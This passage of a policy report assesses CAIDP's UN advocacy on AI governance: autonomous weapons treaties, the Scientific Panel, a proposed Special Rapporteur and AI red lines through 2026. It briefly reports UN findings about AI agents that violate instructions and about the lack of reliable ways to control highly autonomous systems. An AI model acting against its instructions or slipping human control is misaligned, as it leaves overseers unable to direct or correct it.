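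CAIDP's reply is dated 25 May 2024, the last day for inclusion in the Secretary-General's report. That report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), includes the full reply alongside 27 other civil society submissions. CAIDP asked the Assembly to pass a resolution starting negotiations on a binding treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons, keep humans responsible for any use of lethal force, and prohibit integrating AI-enabled autonomous systems with weapons of mass destruction.

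CAIDP argued that AI weapons work on probabilities, can be hacked and may escalate a conflict by accident. Drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it noted that some "loitering" missiles, which circle an area until they find a target, can be flown either by a person or autonomously. After an attack, it may therefore be hard to tell who or what made the decision. CAIDP also wanted loitering missiles classed as weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch an unlimited number of them. This argument is weaker, since one such missile does far less damage than a nuclear or chemical weapon, and the same reasoning about numbers could apply to ordinary missiles.

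The submission doesn't define what the treaty would ban. Several governments told the Secretary-General that some automatic air and missile defences should not count as lethal autonomous weapons, because they are defensive and armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy. CAIDP did not address this. It also listed proportionality and risk assessment among the treaty's main components, which would make more sense for weapons that remain legal under conditions. In the same report, Amnesty International more precisely proposed banning systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems designed to target people, and regulating the rest. This "two-tier" approach has had more influence on the UN debate than a blanket ban.

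The Assembly responded with resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024. The United Nations' voting record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), shows 166 votes in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions. The American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* names the opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia, and notes that the resolution mentions a possible two-tier approach. States agreed to hold informal consultations in New York in 2025, but not to negotiate a treaty, which was CAIDP's central request. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) attributes the lack of agreement on negotiations to vigorous opposition from a small number of states, notably the United States. The large majority is therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty, since the resolution put to the vote left out the most contested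 step.

Later that month, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, on other military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence or recommending targets to a commander. The resolution asked the Secretary-General for another report on states' views. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, pointed out that this report was to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution therefore did little to advance CAIDP's request.

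In November 2024, CAIDP asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful weapons, for a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until comprehensive rules exist. According to a summary of its statement, CAIDP also asked for independent oversight of military AI. An expert group under the Convention has discussed autonomous weapons for years, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Many campaigners therefore wanted the General Assembly to take over the issue.

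A year later, the Assembly passed another resolution, 80/57, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution stresses the role of humans in the use of force. CAIDP wrote in its 2026 index that treaty negotiations had "pushed forward". Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the resolution "extremely disappointing" because it did not launch negotiations, although 42 states had said in September that they were ready to negotiate in the expert group.

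States had not opened treaty negotiations by the time of that vote on 1 December 2025, the latest date for which there is firm evidence on the talks. The expert group was expected to keep working towards an instrument until the end of 2026, the Secretary-General's target date for concluding a treaty.

### How the requests compare with the UN texts

The table includes two UN texts from 2025 where they come closest to what CAIDP had asked for.

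| CAIDP's request | Closest UN text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent and democratic procedures for governing AI | Compact: states negotiate the new AI bodies and consult others | Partial |
| A meaningful role for civil society | Compact: "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" | Full |
| Reporting on AI's effects on privacy, fair trial and equal protection | None | No |
| Continue carrying out UNESCO's recommendation | Compact: states take it into account | Partial |
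| Build capacity in the Global South | Resolution 78/311 and the Compact | Full |
| Ban AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Resolution 78/265: a call to refrain from or cease using it | Partial |
| Start negotiating a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons | Resolution 79/62: informal consultations | No |
| Keep humans responsible for lethal force | Resolution 80/57: stresses the role of humans, without a binding rule | Partial |
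| Keep AI-enabled autonomy out of weapons of mass destruction | A 2025 draft resolution on human control of nuclear command systems, which 118 delegations supported | Partial |

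## What has become of the scientific panel and the special rapporteur since 2024?

States promised a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact but did not decide how either would work. CAIDP sent its recommendations on both to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 14 February 2025, six months before the General Assembly set the terms for both.

### What CAIDP wanted from the panel

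CAIDP recommended measuring the risk of an AI system by its effects on human rights, not by computing power alone. Regulators often use computing power as a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate that figure before releasing a model, but harm to people becomes apparent later, and only if someone looks for it.

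A threshold of this kind misses small systems that do a lot of damage. In its submission on violence against women two weeks later, CAIDP gave the example of VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic abuse is still in danger. Citing research by two Spanish foundations, CAIDP wrote that the system had underestimated the risk. VioGén needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that a chatbot needs, but a wrong score can leave a woman without protection. Computing power roughly indicates what a model might be capable of, but gives almost no information about how a police force or ministry will use it.

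CAIDP also wanted a permanent seat on the panel for a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights, a post that did not exist.

### What the General Assembly decided

The General Assembly set the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Each year the panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the harm a technology does but is not supposed to tell governments to ban it.

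The Assembly did not tell the panel how to measure risk, so the panel may work as CAIDP wanted but doesn't have to. The Assembly also reserved no seat for a Special Rapporteur or any other office-holder. Such a seat would have fitted poorly with the rule that members serve in their personal capacity. A rapporteur could still apply as an individual, since rapporteurs are independent experts and not UN staff.

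Human rights have a clearer place in the Global Dialogue. The Assembly listed their protection among the subjects for discussion, along with transparency, accountability and human oversight, but the Dialogue has no power to make rules.

### Who got onto the panel

CAIDP endorsed five candidates. None of them is among the 40 people on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

| Candidate | Background | On the Advisory Body? | On the panel? |
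|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Dignum | Professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, Sweden | Yes | No |
| Arisa Ema | Scholar of technology and society at the University of Tokyo | Yes | No |
| Alondra Nelson | American sociologist and former acting head of the White House science office | Yes | No |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley | No | No |
| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Philosopher at the University of Pretoria who chaired the experts drafting UNESCO's recommendation | Yes | No |

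This is weak evidence about CAIDP's standing. There were more than 2,600 candidates, so the average chance of a seat was below 2 per cent. Four of CAIDP's five had served on the Advisory Body, and no former member of that body is on the panel, which may mean that the UN preferred new people. The nationality limit could have counted against Nelson, because Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer took the two American places, but it doesn't explain the other results.

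Most of the members are computer scientists or engineers. Only two members' United Nations profiles mention rights. They are Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights at the London School of Economics. The panel also includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Except for Russell, CAIDP's candidates were known mainly for work on ethics and governance, so a panel with several of them would have had a different balance.

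### How the panel's first report treats human rights

The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), "Human rights, information & democracy" is one of seven subject areas, and child safety falls under another. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

One of the panel's findings supports CAIDP's argument about measurement. According to UN News' summary, *‘The science is here’*, dozens of governance instruments around the world try to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but they are fragmented and rarely measure whether they work. The panel also found that many of AI's harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged. The summary presents computing power as a sign of who controls AI: the United States has 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

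Hickok and colleagues emphasise the panel's evidence of human rights violations, increased harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. UN News gives more space to other dangers, such as AI agents that violate instructions, criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, and the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Bengio's statement at the launch was about catastrophic harm. The panel's work clearly includes human rights, but the panel has not made them the standard for judging all AI risk, as CAIDP had hoped it would.

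### The American objection

The panel presented its findings at the first full Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres appealed at the opening for worldwide controls on AI, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the panel's members, while 117 states voted in favour.

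The panel controls nothing, so the objection is partly to what the panel might lead to. But the American position matters a great deal for binding rules, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A treaty without the United States would leave out many of the firms it was meant to restrain.

Agreement has since become harder to reach on milder texts too. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The EU regulates AI strictly at home, so it probably objected to this draft rather than to international rules in general. Still,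 79 is well short of half the UN's membership, and the Assembly had set up the panel by consensus fifteen months earlier.

### The case for a Special Rapporteur

CAIDP also wanted a special rapporteur, and Rotenberg argued for one in a 2024 journal article, *The Imperative for a UN Special Rapporteur on AI and Human Rights*. CAIDP cites the article for the argument that rapporteurs can act quickly and draw public attention to abuses by governments and others. CAIDP has asked for a rapporteur in letters to the Human Rights Council's leadership and in submissions on other subjects, including its statement to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

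Rapporteurs are unpaid and cannot issue binding orders, but they are useful because they can take up individual cases. If police wrongly arrested someone because of a facial recognition match, that person could write to a rapporteur, who could ask the government and the software company for an explanation and later publish the exchange. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue would take up the arrest. This is the best argument for the post, and it is also why the panel has not made a rapporteur unnecessary.

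CAIDP adds that a rapporteur's findings would feed into the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records. CAIDP thinks this would let the UN monitor AI and report incidents promptly. That seems optimistic, because each country comes up for review only about once every five years. A rapporteur's own letters and reports would be much faster.

CAIDP argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the UN should have one "horizontal" mandate that covers women and girls along with every other human rights subject. For example, a system that scores welfare claimants for fraud can affect privacy, equality and the right to social security all at once, and a specialist in any one of these may miss the rest.

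### Overlap and money

Existing UN experts cover many of these issues. Cecilia Bailliet, the independent expert on solidarity, reported to the General Assembly on AI in *Human rights and international solidarity* (2024). *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (UN Human Rights Council, 2025), by the working group on business and human rights, examines how governments and companies buy and use AI. In June 2026, Irene Khan, the rapporteur on freedom of expression, presented a report on governing the digital sphere in the age of AI, according to GICJ (2026), a Geneva human rights group. The UN has also had a rapporteur on privacy since 2015.

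CAIDP replies that a dedicated mandate would coordinate this work and build on what the privacy rapporteur has done. The number of reports gives some support to both sides, because AI is getting attention without a new post, but only piecemeal, from the angle of one mandate at a time. But rapporteurs can already send joint letters when a case involves several rights. CAIDP has not explained who would lead on a case such as AI surveillance of journalists, which would concern the experts on privacy, expression and AI.

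Funding is a more immediate obstacle, because a new rapporteur would need staff from the High Commissioner's office. In July 2025 the Human Rights Council expressed concern that the office lacked the funds for some activities in 2025 or 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025). By October 2026, cuts to reporting and resources were affecting about one in four of the Council's thematic mandates, according to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), which collects civil society groups' views on the Council's 63rd session.

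CAIDP wrote that it was "mindful of the need to sustain capacity and resource management" and argued that a dedicated mandate would be the most efficient way to coordinate the UN's work. It did not give a cost or name a source of funds. The proposed post would add to existing work rather than replace any of it, which weakens the efficiency argument. Widening the privacy rapporteur's mandate would probably cost less, but it would give one overstretched expert a much bigger job.

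Another difficulty for CAIDP is that the Council's leadership cannot create the post. A government would have to propose it in a draft resolution and persuade the others to support it, as Brazil and Germany did for the privacy rapporteur.

### Resolution 63/15

The Council had a good opportunity on 6 October 2026, when it adopted resolution 63/15 on the implications of AI for human rights without a vote. Bangladesh led the group that tabled it, which also included Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal (bdnews24, 2026).

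The resolution almost certainly does not create a Special Rapporteur. La Télé's *le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss wire report, describes the follow-up as a discussion at the Council in June 2027 and a report from the High Commissioner in a year's time. It mentions no new post. Neither do the civil society groups that assessed the resolution, though a rapporteur would have been major news for them. This follow-up is far from regular monitoring of what governments do with AI.

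Yuval Shany, a law professor and former chair of the Human Rights Committee, summarised the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The Council had adopted resolutions on new digital technologies before, but Shany called this the first detailed one devoted to AI's effects on human rights. Under the resolution, states should consider those effects when they write their own rules and counter the negative ones. The preamble supports human rights due diligence and impact assessments, which CAIDP had also asked for in a 2025 statement to member states. Shany welcomed the resolution but judged that it falls short in several ways.

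According to ISHR, civil society groups regretted that the Council did not deal sufficiently with surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on historically marginalised groups. The gap on surveillance matters to CAIDP because biometric mass surveillance is one of the uses it most wants banned. The International Commission of Jurists responded more favourably. In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, Velez (2026) called the adoption particularly noteworthy and cited the passage against leaving technical capacity in the hands of a few.

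CAIDP first asked in 2022 for each government to report on its own conduct. That reporting is also missing from these accounts, although the High Commissioner will report once on AI and human rights.

### The four requests of September 2025

CAIDP put the special rapporteur first among four requests to the General Assembly in its statement of 22 September 2025. By early December 2026, states had not fully met any of them.

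| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Create a Special Rapporteur for AI and human rights | No post |
| Set red lines for AI systems that undermine human rights, and terminate those in use | Support from the High Commissioner, but no list that states have agreed |
| Ban lethal autonomous weapons | No treaty; Guterres was still asking for negotiations on 24 November |
| Endorse the Council of Europe's convention on AI | No sign of an endorsement |

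The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join. The Assembly could encourage them to, but CAIDP was asking all UN members to back a text that most of them had not helped write. Fewer than 60 states took part in the negotiations, and China and Russia were not among them.

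### Red lines after Türk's call

The request for red lines has gained more support. On the day of CAIDP's statement, Maria Ressa presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN. The call, signed by more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Bengio also signed it, so both co-chairs of the Scientific Panel have publicly backed red lines, although the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

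Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the idea on 7 September 2026 at the opening of the Human Rights Council's session. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reports that he called on governments to agree on red lines and establish independent verification of AI safety. He addressed the call for red lines to governments that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains, and said he would also write to the companies. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his complaint that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology.

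Türk and CAIDP may want different prohibitions. Türk was speaking about the dangers of increasingly powerful systems, while the practices CAIDP wants banned, such as emotion recognition, need only existing and fairly modest ones. A government could limit the most advanced models and still let police use all their cameras. Verification would also differ, since inspectors would visit AI developers to check limits on advanced models and police forces to check bans on practices such as emotion recognition.

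A month after Türk spoke, the Council adopted resolution 63/15. According to La Télé's summary, AI must comply with international law from design to use, and any application that fails to respect human rights must be banned. That goes further than the General Assembly's 2024 call to "refrain from or cease" using such systems, unless the wire report shortened similar wording. Even if the resolution does require a ban, it has the same weakness as the Assembly's call, because it names no prohibited use.

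### What CAIDP asked of the next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. In their November article, Hickok and colleagues wrote that a key task for the next Secretary-General would be to build on the panel's Preliminary Report and on four initiatives Guterres announced at the Global Dialogue: a pledge on child safety, a network for AI capacity-building, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency.

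This request is mostly for continuity. It is realistic because a Secretary-General can keep such programmes going without a vote, although the fund will need donors and companies will need to honour the pledge. Governments decide on the rapporteur and the red lines, so the Secretary-General can only press them on these.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His successor will have to decide whether to pursue those talks despite American opposition. The successor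 will also propose the next members of the Scientific Panel, if still in office when the current terms end in early 2029.
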